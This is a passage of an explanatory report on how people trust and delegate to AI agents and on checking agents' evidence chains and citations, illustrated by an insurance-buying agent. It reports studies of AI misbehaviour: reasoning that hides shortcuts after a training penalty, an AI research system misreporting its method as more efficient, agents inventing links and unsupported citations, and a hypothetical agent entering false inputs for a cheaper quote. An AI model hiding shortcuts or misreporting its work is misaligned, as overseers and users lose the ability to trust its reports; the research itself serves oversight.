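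These estimates affected what people delegated. A 10-point higher estimate raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about 21%, while a 10-point increase in people's confidence in their own ability lowered those odds by about 14%. Actual accuracy on the previous task had no detectable effect on people's starting estimates, made before they saw any answers in the new task, beyond its effect on what they believed. Each additional point on a five-point scale of trust in automation was associated with a starting estimate about 8 points higher.

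Trust can also affect how people feel about the finished work without improving it. In Ma and colleagues' study, participants who were more willing to trust and delegate to AI beforehand were more confident in the result afterwards (rank correlation 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. Seven of the 12 novices were also less involved in supervising the AI than they had said they would be, and none were more involved. However, they had been describing their usual work, and this task was unfamiliar.

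The carry-over seems at first to conflict with the experiment by Pochampally and colleagues, in which students trusted the same agent less when it sent an email than when it compared internships. The researchers suggest that beliefs about an agent's competence may carry over while preferences about its autonomy depend on the task. For example, a user could believe that an agent is good at buying things and still want to approve each purchase. This explanation fits the students' ratings, since average trust ranged only from 3.80 to 3.95 out of 5 on the four tasks other than the email.

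Delegation regret also occurred in a low-stakes task. The agent planned a schedule and saved it as a file without mentioning the file, which surprised 8 of the 20 students even though the schedule was useful. When asked what safeguards they wanted, 15 chose better previews before actions and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that such prompts would be poor at catching errors, especially if there were many of them. But they also let users decide whether the agent should act at all. A student who previews an email may miss a factual mistake and still realise that they don't want to send it yet. A prompt before the agent buys policy B would let the user decide whether to go ahead, even if they never opened the policy, but someone or something else would have to check the flood cover.

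### Whether trust is the right target

Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration has become too general a goal for designers. They distinguish "small-world" decisions, where the possible outcomes and the person's goals are known, from "large-world" decisions, where some of these are unknown or still changing. Calibration suits small worlds, but in a large world the AI may even change what the user wants, and so change the standard for judging its advice.

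They propose that AI could help with decisions at three levels. When buying insurance, the first is which policy to buy. The second is how to choose, for example by delegating to the agent, asking a broker, or following a rule such as "renew unless the price rises by 10%". The third is what the decision is about, including whether the household needs flood cover or should instead save the money for repairs. Calibrated trust helps with one question at the second level, whether to delegate to this agent. A designer who concentrates on calibrating trust may neglect the other questions.

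The best reply is that designers should keep calibration but that it needs a better definition. Guo and colleagues, whose work Benk and Sokol discuss, measure reliance against the best decisions a person could make with the available information, given what each outcome is worth to them. Hullman and colleagues argue that many experiments on AI-assisted decisions don't specify the problem well enough to show that participants chose badly. On this view, researchers should specify the problem more carefully before judging reliance. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only once the goals and options are settled, which excludes the decisions they care about most. They also admit that their alternative, judging how well someone made a decision instead of how it turned out, is hard to put into practice.

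The reply is convincing for the mistakes in these experiments, because the planted command was dangerous and the code did ignore refunds, whatever the participants' goals were. Most testers approved the command, and participants missed most of the silent defects, so helping people think about their goals would not have been enough. Benk and Sokol's objection is stronger for questions without a correct answer, such as how much risk to accept.

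Even when there is a correct answer, trust and confidence are poor measures of a design's success. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface made people more confident and seemed to save time, but people caught no more of the agent's errors with it than with the usual display.

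## What an evidence chain is made of

The evidence chain behind the purchase of policy B is a form of provenance, the record of where something came from and what people or programs did to produce it.

*PROV-DM* (W3C, 2013), a web standard for describing provenance, was published long before there were AI agents that shop. It represents an object's history as a graph, a set of nodes with links between them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on recording what agents do, extends this model. Its most important addition is a link showing that a source supports a claim. PROV can record that a program took a sentence from a document, but not whether the document gives good reason to believe the sentence.

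### Things with content and events that happened

PROV has three kinds of node. The documentation for prov, a software library based on the standard, illustrates them with examples. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity, such as editing the file, happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

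Wang and colleagues build their chains from things and events, and record people and programs only to show who was responsible. An evidence unit is a thing with content that someone could compare with other content. Examples are the user's request, the policy document, a price quote, a claim and the final message. An execution unit is an event that somebody or something carried out at a particular time, such as a search, a visit to a web page or a payment.

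Ordinary logs often put an event and its data into one entry. An entry for an insurance quote might contain the request, the address the agent entered and the $440 price that came back. In the graph, the request is an event, and the address and the price are separate things linked to it. A user can then check the price against the budget and, separately, check whether the agent requested the quote for the right house.

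### Nine relations in four families

Wang and colleagues' model has nine kinds of link, or relations, grouped into four families by how someone could check whether a link holds. For support, one compares the contents of two items. For derivation, one asks whether the agent made one item out of another. For causal dependence, one asks what would have happened without the item. Procedure covers what the software running the agent can log.

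| Family | Relation | Meaning | Insurance example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Support | An item gives good reason to accept a claim or take a step | A clause granting flood cover supports the claim that policy B covers flooding |
| Support | Contradict | Two items cannot both be true of the same moment | A comparison site lists flood cover for policy B, but the policy excludes it |
| Support | Invalidate | Later evidence of at least equal authority makes an item unusable | The insurer withdraws flood cover, so the agent can no longer rely on its earlier claim |
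| Derivation | Derive | The agent made one item by copying, summarising or otherwise transforming another | The agent's notes summarise the flood clause |
| Causal dependence | Trigger | An item or event made a step happen | A failed payment leads the agent to try again |
| Causal dependence | Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without an item or an earlier step | The agent fills in a form with an address from its memory |
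| Procedure | Use | The software gave an item to a step | The agent receives three comparison pages before it writes its notes |
| Procedure | Generate | A step produced an item | A quote request returns a price |
| Procedure | Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | A price of $475 overwrites $440 in the agent's notes |

Some of these are easy to confuse. Trigger concerns whether a step happened at all, while Depend-on concerns how it went. A step can use ten documents and depend on only one of them. Contradict means that two items conflict, without specifying which is wrong. Invalidate identifies the item the agent should stop using but keeps it in the record, so that a later reader can see what the agent believed at the time.

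The order of two events is not enough to establish a relation between them. If the agent opened the policy at 10:02 and paid at 10:03, the policy may still have had no effect on the payment.

Evidence can be weak or strong, so support needs a threshold. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a source supports a claim if its content, taken as given, raises the grounds for the claim above a level the judges fixed in advance. That level depends on the task. A product photo might be enough to establish the colour of a phone case, but a tick on a comparison site should not be enough to establish that a policy covers floods.

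Support is judged "taking the content as given", so a source can support a claim that is false. If a comparison site states that policy B pays for flood damage, the statement supports that claim even if the site is wrong. A user therefore also has to consider whether the source is reliable, which is a reason to prefer the policy document to the comparison site.

### What influences a decision need not justify it

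Suppose a comparison site gives policy B a badge reading "Best for flood zones", and the agent chooses B because of it. The badge influenced the decision, but if the insurer paid for it, the badge is weak evidence that B covers flooding. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent acts on a false memory. The record should include the memory as a cause of the action but not as a justification for it.

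Justification can also exist without influence. An insurer's document that grants flood cover supports the claim about policy B even if the agent never opened it. Support depends only on the contents of the two items, so someone can judge it without knowing anything about the run.

A log of events therefore cannot establish that a conclusion was justified. It might record that the agent opened the policy, wrote "policy B covers flooding" and paid, but the same entries would appear if the policy excluded floods. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, some people accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. They took good evidence about what the agent did as evidence that the answer was right.

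More detailed logging does not solve the problem, because even a log of every word the model produced would not contain a judgement about support. Such a log would also cost more to store and could expose private data. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers who want others to be able to audit an agent log each step and spend the rest of the budget on a way to replay runs and a procedure for judging support.

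### The chain behind the purchase

The table below shows the main links behind the purchase of policy B. "Choice of B" means the agent's judgement that B meets the user's request. Each link lists the earlier item first, although Wang and colleagues draw some links in the other direction.

| Earlier item | Relation | Later item | Question the link answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy document | Use | Step in which the agent read it | Did the agent have the document? |
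| Flood clause in the document | Derive | Claim that policy B covers flooding | Where did the claim come from? |
| Flood clause in the document | Support | Claim that policy B covers flooding | Does the clause give good reason to accept the claim? |
| Claim that policy B covers flooding | Support | Choice of B | Does the claim justify choosing B? |
| Choice of B | Trigger | Purchase | Did the agent buy B because it had chosen it? |
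| Choice of B | Support | Purchase | Did the agent have good reason to buy B? |
| Purchase | Generate | Insurer's confirmation | Which step produced the confirmation? |

A second branch would run from the $440 quote to the claim that policy B is within budget, and then to the choice of B. The choice depends on both claims, so anyone judging whether one of them justifies it has to assume the other is true.

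Without the support link between the flood clause and the claim, the user can still see that the agent had the policy document, took its claim from the flood clause, chose B and paid for it. But the user can no longer tell from the record whether there is good reason to think that policy B covers flooding, which is what they care about most.

If the agent dropped an exclusion when it summarised the clause, the derivation link would still be correct because the claim came from the clause, but a support link would be false. Wang and colleagues call this an attributable hallucination because a reader can trace the false claim to a real source.

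The gap depends on which link is missing. Without the derivation link, the user could read the clause and confirm the cover, but would not know whether the agent had relied on the clause or on a comparison site that happened to be right. If it had relied on the site, its next purchase might be wrong even though this one was fine. Without the trigger link, the user could not rule out that the agent bought B by accident while trying to open the full terms. The assistant in the earlier complaint reportedly made a similar mistake when it cancelled a flight while trying to display its cancellation terms.

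A chain can fail even if every link holds, because support does not always carry over from one link to the next. Suppose the clause covers flooding up to $5,000. It supports the claim that policy B covers flooding, and that claim supports choosing B for a user who asked for flood cover. But the clause is a poor reason to choose B if a flood could cause $80,000 of damage. The agent left out the limit when it summarized the clause, and every later step relied on that summary. A user who has time for only one check should therefore compare the original clause with what they need, instead of checking that each step follows from the one before.

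The last support link in the table raises a further problem because a purchase is an event and has no content to compare with the evidence. The evidence must therefore support the purchase's precondition, meaning what must be true for the purchase to be justified. If the only precondition is that B meets the request, the choice of B supports the purchase. If the user must also approve the purchase, the agent needs evidence of that approval. None of the nine relations links an action directly to the permission for it, and Wang and colleagues consider such a relation a candidate for a tenth.

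### A shorter view for checking evidence

The full graph of even a short run contains many links that a user checking the flood cover does not need. Wang and colleagues define a simpler view that keeps the links for support and derivation and drops those for causal dependence and procedure. It also adds a "candidate" link wherever one of the agent's steps could have carried content from a source to a claim, but nobody has recorded whether the source supports the claim.

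If the agent had three comparison pages in its context when it wrote that policy B covers flooding, each page would get a candidate link to that claim. These links show where false information could have come in, so they can serve as a list of things to check, but they do not mean that the agent relied on the pages.

In Wang and colleagues' worked example, an agent bases a claim partly on a stored memory, calls a tool and writes an answer. New evidence then contradicts the memory. The simpler view keeps 7 of the full graph's 20 links and adds 4 candidate links. One of these connects the memory to the final answer, so readers can see that discredited information may have reached the answer.

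The simpler view does not show how the agent behaved. Two runs that reach the same claims from the same sources can look identical in it, even if one agent went straight to the policy and the other tried several false roof dates to get a lower quote. A user who suspects an agent of trying false inputs needs the full graph.

### How a link comes to exist

Links also differ in how much one can rely on them, depending on who or what created them. The software that runs the agent can record a link as the event happens. A person or another model can infer it afterwards. The agent can also declare it, for example by citing a source. Wang and colleagues accept these origins for each relation:

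| Relation | Recorded by the software | Inferred afterwards | Declared by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use, Generate | Yes | No | No |
| Trigger, Update | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Depend-on | No | Yes | No |
| Derive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Support, Contradict, Invalidate | No | Yes | Yes |

Recorded links are the easiest to verify, because anyone with the log can reproduce them. If the software automatically retries a failed payment, it can record that the failure triggered the retry, but if the model decided to try again, someone has to infer the cause.

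To test whether a step depended on an item, researchers can remove the item, run the agent again and see whether the step changes. For the "Best for flood zones" badge, they would delete it from the page and see whether the agent still chose policy B. They need to run each version many times, because agents often behave differently when they repeat a task. If the agent chose B in 16 of 20 runs with the badge and 7 of 20 without it, the badge probably influenced the choice. The test also needs a simulated checkout so that the agent doesn't buy a real policy on each run.

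Replays can miss an influence too. If two comparison sites show the same badge, removing either one alone might not change the agent's choice, even though removing both would lead it to choose another policy.

Deciding whether a source supports a claim requires a judgement about content, and the quality of the link depends on who makes that judgement and how carefully. A single accuracy figure for a whole evidence chain can therefore mislead. A chain with hundreds of correctly recorded page visits and one wrong judgement about the flood clause could score over 99%.

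### Why a citation is the weakest link

A citation is the agent's own statement that a source supports a claim. Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest kind, because a source can be real and relevant without supporting the claim. They distinguish two ways in which citations and support can come apart:

- A citation error occurs when the agent cites a source that does not support the claim.
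- An attribution gap occurs when a source supports the claim but the agent does not cite it.

For the insurance purchase, a citation error is the more dangerous of the two. The model that misread the policy also writes the citation, so the same misunderstanding can affect both. An agent that thinks "water damage" includes floods will cite the water damage clause, and the citation will look just like a correct one.

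A citation does not establish where a claim came from. The agent might have taken the claim from a comparison site, or produced it from what it learned in training, and then looked for a policy clause to cite for it. Software can record that the agent opened the policy before it wrote the claim. This rules out a citation to a document the agent never opened, but the agent could still have misread the policy.

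Citations are still useful because they let the user go straight to the cited clause, but they help only if the user reads it. The green check marks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface could also reassure users without helping them, because the marks repeated what the agent's trace indicated. A display could reduce the risk of empty reassurance by distinguishing "the agent cites this clause" from "someone has checked this clause".

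### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. The model generates this text just as it generates the answer, so the text is not a recording of how the model reached its decision. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the text's statements about causes and sources as declarations. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory that it leaves out of its written reasoning.

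Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that the written reasoning of models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet is sometimes unfaithful.

Training can make the problem worse. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for cheating by taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

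Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's reasoning contained terms related to shortcuts 61% less often. Meanwhile, signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who had judged the model only by its reasoning would have thought it was cheating less.

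If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. This is a rough estimate, because signs of shortcuts are not a count of them.

The finding comes from one small training run that was not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which makes it more likely that the penalty caused the fall.

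At the end of the run, the model's reasoning still mentioned about 64% of its shortcuts, so it was worth reading. But reasoning that mentioned no shortcut had become weaker evidence that the model had not taken one. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 20% of runs and its reasoning never mentions one it did not take. If the reasoning omits 11.2% of the shortcuts, a run with no shortcut mentioned has about a 3% chance of containing one. If it omits 36.4%, the chance is about 8%.

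An admission in the agent's reasoning is therefore more informative to the user than the lack of one. If the insurance agent writes "I don't know when the roof was replaced, so I'll enter 2019", the user has found a mistake to correct. If the reasoning doesn't mention the roof, the user still needs to check the submitted form, which the software can record without relying on the agent's account.

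### Gaps in the research

Nobody seems to have measured how often agents get a whole evidence chain right. None of the 25 benchmark entries in Wang and colleagues' catalogue tests a complete chain, from sources and tool results through memory and intermediate claims to the final answer, its effects and any repairs. Benchmarks that check citations label whether a source supports a claim, but they don't cover tool use. Many tool-use benchmarks record what the agent did but lack these labels. One benchmark could therefore test whether an agent cites the right flood clause, and another whether it completes the purchase correctly, without either testing whether the clause justified the purchase.

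To fill this gap, researchers would need to publish replayable runs with labels for the links between items, not more tasks of the same kind. Those labels are hard to produce because people can reasonably draw different graphs of the same run. For example, they may disagree about whether a decision depended on a page that the agent read but did not need.

Wang and colleagues suggest three ways to handle such disagreements. Researchers could accept any graph from an agreed set, score each link separately and give less weight to disputed ones, or score against the smallest set of links that explains the result. With the last method, if two comparison sites both led the agent to policy B and either would have been enough, the graph would include only one of them. With any of these methods, researchers would also have to report how often the people labelling the links agree, because this limits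 how accurate any score can be.

Existing systems are similarly fragmented. Systems that check claims against sources mostly work on retrieved documents and final answers, and systems that block unsafe actions often do not check whether evidence supports a claim. None of the memory systems in the survey fully handles conflicts between stored items or checks them against evidence. An agent that saved "policy B covers flooding" could reuse that claim at renewal even if the insurer had since changed the policy. The systems' descriptions also mention no protection against someone later altering a trace.

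Wang and colleagues found these gaps in the 71 works they reviewed, and they may have missed other relevant works. They started from 15 works and followed citations in both directions instead of searching databases systematically. They selected the works and rated the benchmarks themselves, without an independent second rater, so we don't know how often someone else would have agreed. Seventeen of the works are preprints that had not been peer reviewed. Several of these concern systems that record or restrict what agents do as they run, so the survey's conclusions about such systems are less certain than those about citations.

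## Checking that sources support the conclusion

When an agent cites a policy clause, it is only asserting that the clause supports its claim, so someone still has to compare the two. Suppose the insurance agent sends a fuller message after the purchase: "Policy B covers flooding and costs $440 a year. It has a $1,000 deductible and no waiting period, and the insurer takes claims by phone at any hour." The message has six citations and looks well researched.

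### One answer, claim by claim

A checker, who may be a person or a model, starts by splitting the message into single claims. The first sentence contains two. If it ended with one citation to the insurer's quote, both would look supported, even though the quote gives only the price. The whole message contains five claims:

| Claim | Cited source | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy B covers flooding | Comparison site | No, it has a tick beside "water damage" |
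| It costs $440 a year | Insurer's quote | Yes |
| The deductible is $1,000 | Policy document | Yes |
| | Comparison site | No, it doesn't mention a deductible |
| There is no waiting period | None | |
| The insurer takes claims by phone at any hour | Insurer's website | Yes |
| | Policy document | Yes |

Next, the checker finds the passage behind each citation, since a link to a 40-page policy doesn't show where the support is. A model doing this might invent a passage. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated checker in which the model has to copy passages word for word and the software confirms that they appear in the source. An exact quotation can still mislead if it leaves out context. "We pay for flood damage" might come from a sentence that continues "only if you have bought the flood endorsement".

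The checker also confirms that the source exists and is current. If a link is dead, the page may have been removed or may never have existed. The checker compares the document's version and date with those of the policy the user bought, because a working link may still lead to last year's wording.

The checker can then judge whether the passage supports the claim, which a tick beside "water damage" does not do for flood cover.

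Because the agent chose which passages to cite, the checker reads those and also looks for passages that contradict the claim. For a claim about flood cover, that means reading the exclusions, the policy's definition of "flood" and any endorsements.

Finally, the checker asks whether the claims would justify the decision if they were all true. A $440 premium doesn't meet a $450 limit if the insurer adds $25 in tax. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine learning experiments and writes papers about them. Its task was to make training use less computation. Real measurements showed that its new method improved accuracy but needed 23% more computation, yet its paper presented the method as more efficient.

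A user with little time can skip the phone line and check only the flood cover and the price, on which the purchase depends.

### Citation precision and recall

Researchers summarise such checks with two measures:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims that their cited sources support / all claims that need a citation

Four of the six citations in the insurance message support their claims, so the message's precision is 4/6, or 67%. The cited sources support three of the five claims (the price, the deductible and the phone line), so the message's recall is 3/5, or 60%.

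To measure recall, the checker considers a claim's sources together. The total price might come from a premium on one page and a fee on another, and neither page would establish it alone. Anyone measuring precision therefore needs a rule for citations that only partly support a claim.

Citation precision and recall can differ widely. On 50 research questions, Hirsch and colleagues found a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 64.5% for AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia. Most of its citations were good, but about a third of its claims lacked adequate ones. A reader who opened a few links at random would overestimate how well the claims were supported.

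Both measures also weight every claim equally. The insurance agent could raise its precision to 80% by deleting the citation for flood cover, which would leave the claim just as doubtful. It could raise its recall to 80% by adding five well-sourced facts about the insurer's history. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the sources support the one claim the user cares about.

### A standard for auditability

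Rasheed and colleagues propose a broader standard for research agents, with four measures:

- Coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to sources.
- Soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough to pass a set threshold.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim.

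Soundness has the same form as citation precision. Coverage differs from recall because it counts any claim a reader can trace to a source, even if the source doesn't support it. In the insurance message, coverage could be as high as 80%, since only the claim about the waiting period has no source. Soundness and coverage are easy to confuse. In their own worked example, Rasheed and colleagues explain a soundness score by counting claims with complete paths, which is what coverage measures.

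If the agent's sources disagree about both the deductible and the flood cover, and the agent reports only the disagreement about the deductible, its contradiction transparency is 1/2. This measure is hard to apply because someone first has to find all the conflicts. An agent could also score well by reading fewer sources and so finding fewer conflicts.

Rasheed and colleagues argue that research agents tend to lose contradictions because of how they search. Many systems look for text that is similar to the query, so a search may return both "policy B covers floods" and "policy B does not cover floods" without indicating that they conflict. This is a good reason not to treat similarity as support, but a model that reads both sentences can still notice the conflict.

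Under the standard's basic test, checking a claim must take far less effort than producing it. Reviewers may use only the agent's output, the record linking claims to evidence, and the cited sources. If they have to repeat the experiments or reconstruct the reasoning from logs, the agent fails. The AI Scientist failed because independent evaluators spent hours going through its code and logs to find out what had gone wrong with the efficiency claim, about as much work as doing the research themselves.

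The time needed to check an agent's work has to be compared with the time a person would need to do the work, because an agent may write a report in two minutes and almost no human check is much faster. If choosing an insurance policy would take the user 90 minutes and checking the price and flood clause takes five, the agent has saved time even after the check. If the agent reports only that it "compared the policies carefully", the user has to repeat the comparison to check the choice.

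One objection is that better models will make such records unnecessary. Rasheed and colleagues reply that readers need to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is correct. Their reply is convincing when the user has no other way to tell that the agent was right. It is weaker when the agent has long given correct answers on the same kind of task, since the user might then reasonably check only a sample of its answers.

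### How often citations fail

Sometimes the cited page does not even exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten models and research agents and found that between 5% and 18% did not open. The researchers then looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Between 3% and 13% of all links had no archived copy and had probably never existed, though this count would include any real page that the archive missed.

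Two "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. Google's agent gave 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them, while OpenAI's gave 41 and invented 3.5%.

Broken links are largely fixable. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. A smaller model called the tool but kept proposing links it had already flagged. The tool tests only whether a page opens, so a model could replace a dead link with a working one that doesn't support the claim.

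Support fails much more often than links do. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports, using 130 research questions. Software paired each claim with its citations and fetched the pages. A language model then judged whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the claim. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
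|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who opens a link to see whether it looks right will therefore usually find a real page on the right subject, even when the page doesn't establish the claim. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, but newer versions didn't always do better. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5.

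The figures may be somewhat too harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures.

Citations were less likely to support a model's claims when the model could search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models mixed up facts as they gathered more sources. Longer searches may also have led to more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

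Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source research systems on 20 questions and measured recall of 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original documents, so some of its claims may have had good sources that readers couldn't reach. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source that didn't contain it.

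Each system divided the work among several agents, and the researchers traced errors to the agents that introduced them. In AI-Q, the main agent, which assembled the final report from the other agents' notes, introduced 84.7% of the errors in that report. About 31% of the final errors were hallucinations, and most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

Agents did much better when they worked from one document at a time. AI-Q's extracts from single documents were faulty in 3.8% of cases, while its summaries of several search results had errors in 62.0% of sentences. Giving the main agent the extracts instead of another agent's notes raised precision from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. The gain in recall is not much larger than its statistical uncertainty. Still, someone buying insurance has good reason to ask for the exact flood clause instead of a summary of everything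 the agent read.

### How accurate automated checkers are

Most of these figures come from language models acting as judges, so their accuracy depends on how well those models check citations. Even checking whether a source exists is hard to automate. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automated lookup agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample. The lookup could not distinguish a nonexistent work from one missing from its databases.

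Errors in extracting references can make fabricated citations seem more common than they are. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) corrects his earlier finding that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no identifiable work. The software had extracted the references from PDF files and garbled many of them. When he read the original source files and reviewed the doubtful cases by hand, he found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

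The improved software also missed most of the actual fabrications. Its first pass flagged 49 references, including only 5 of the 13 fabricated ones. Nine of the fabrications mixed details of real publications with invented authors and altered titles. Two of these nine had the correct identifier for the work they distorted, so a checker that only confirmed identifiers would have accepted them.

The rate at which automated checkers match human judgments of whether a source supports a claim varies with the task and the number of possible verdicts. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that three models matched human annotators on 80% to 95% of verdicts when the only options were "supported" and "unsupported". In *Peerify* (2026), automated labels with four options matched human consensus on 90.3% of 300 claims from peer reviews. With six options, the checker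 that Hirsch and colleagues used matched people on 76% of 50 sentences. In *GANDR* (2026), a legal checker with four options matched two law-trained annotators 45.8% of the time, although the annotators agreed with each other on 88.5% of claims.

Many disagreements are about how much support each verdict requires. The legal checker and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked full support but chose different verdicts. In *Peerify*, the differences were mostly about what counts as partial support, which the human annotators also had to discuss. Models also differ in strictness. GPT-5.2 flagged as unsupported 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted. A majority vote among several models doesn't settle how much support each verdict should require, so *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) recommends comparing the models' verdicts with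 examples that people have labelled.

Claims that something is absent, such as "there is no waiting period", are especially hard to check. There may be no single passage that establishes the claim, so the checker has to read the whole policy. A checker can also miss a claim if the software drops it when splitting up the answer.

Even a fairly accurate checker produces many false alarms when most claims are supported. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are unsupported and the checker judges 90% of each kind correctly. It flags 9 of the 10 unsupported claims, but also 9 of the 90 supported ones, so half of its warnings are wrong. Of the 82 claims it passes, only one is unsupported. Such a checker can help a person decide what to read first, but its warnings don't prove that a claim is unsupported.

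The same errors distort published failure rates. If the judge in Onweller and colleagues' study had this accuracy, a measured support rate of 77% would imply a true rate of about 84%, and a measured 39% would imply about 36%. The best models would look better and the worst slightly worse, but the share of pages that support the claim would still be far below the share that are relevant.

### When sources repeat each other

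Three sources that support the same claim may amount to only one piece of evidence if they aren't independent. Suppose all three comparison sites list flood cover for policy B. Their agreement is strong evidence if each site examined the policy separately, but if two of them copied the third, their listings add almost nothing to the third site's.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each independent source multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the source is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false:

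new odds = old odds × ratio for source 1 × ratio for source 2 × ratio for source 3

Suppose a comparison site lists flood cover for 80% of the policies that include it and, by mistake, for 20% of those that don't. A listing then multiplies the odds that a policy includes flood cover by 4. Starting from even odds, three independent listings raise them to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%. If two of the sites copied the third, their listings add no evidence, because they would repeat the third's whether or not it was right. The odds are then 4 to 1, or 80%.

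Users rarely know whether sites have copied each other, but even a suspicion of copying makes the conclusion less certain. The probability of flood cover is 86% if there is a 50% chance that all three listings come from one page, and 95% if that chance is 10%. Copying accounts for most of the risk of a shared mistake, because a single copied page is wrong 20% of the time, while three independent sites would all be wrong only 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

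Even odds are also too high a starting point, because most home policies in the United States exclude flooding. If the user starts with a 10% chance that policy B covers it, three independent listings raise this to 88%, but three copies of one listing raise it to only 31%. Reading the policy would help much more. If its flood clause is worded in a way that is 50 times as likely in a policy that covers flooding as in one that doesn't, reading it raises the 31% to 96%.

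Sites can share a mistake without copying each other. For example, three sites might receive the same data from an insurer and all wrongly list "water damage" as flood cover. Identical wording, matching errors and links to the same page are signs of a common origin, and publication dates can help show which page came first.

Repeating a false claim across several documents can make a research agent more likely to accept it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), researchers gave Google's Gemini Deep Research misleading documents while it could also search the web. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27% of cases with one such document and 54% with three. A fourth and fifth made little difference. Adding documents had much less effect on the open-source systems in the study.

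### Whether models notice a shared origin

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models recognise this kind of repetition. It uses "laundering" to mean presenting a weakly sourced claim as established because several pages repeat it. In one invented example, every page gives 1204 as the founding year of a town called Veramoor, but the citations all lead back to an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini called the date "widely documented".

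The first experiment tested whether models could tell first-hand evidence from relayed evidence. A witness reported a fact to a second source, who passed it to a third, and so on for up to six steps. Only the second source heard it first-hand from the witness, and everyone after that had a relayed report. Four of the twelve models made no mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini classed 41 of 60 relayed reports as first-hand, even when the prompt listed who had told whom.

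The models then answered questions in 100 scenarios like the Veramoor example. Seven presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of scenarios. The other five, GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models, did so in at most 5%. These five accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims that had independent primary sources, so general caution doesn't explain their low rates.

However, the text of the original page often made its weakness obvious. To find out whether models also used the links between pages, Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only which pages cited which. The table shows how often some of the models treated a claim as established:

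| Model | One shared origin (of 100) | Two independent origins (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers substantially when the links changed. Sonnet and Haiku had done well in the earlier scenarios mainly because the original page looked unreliable. If three comparison sites repeat a mistaken claim from a professional-looking page, models like Sonnet and Haiku may accept it.

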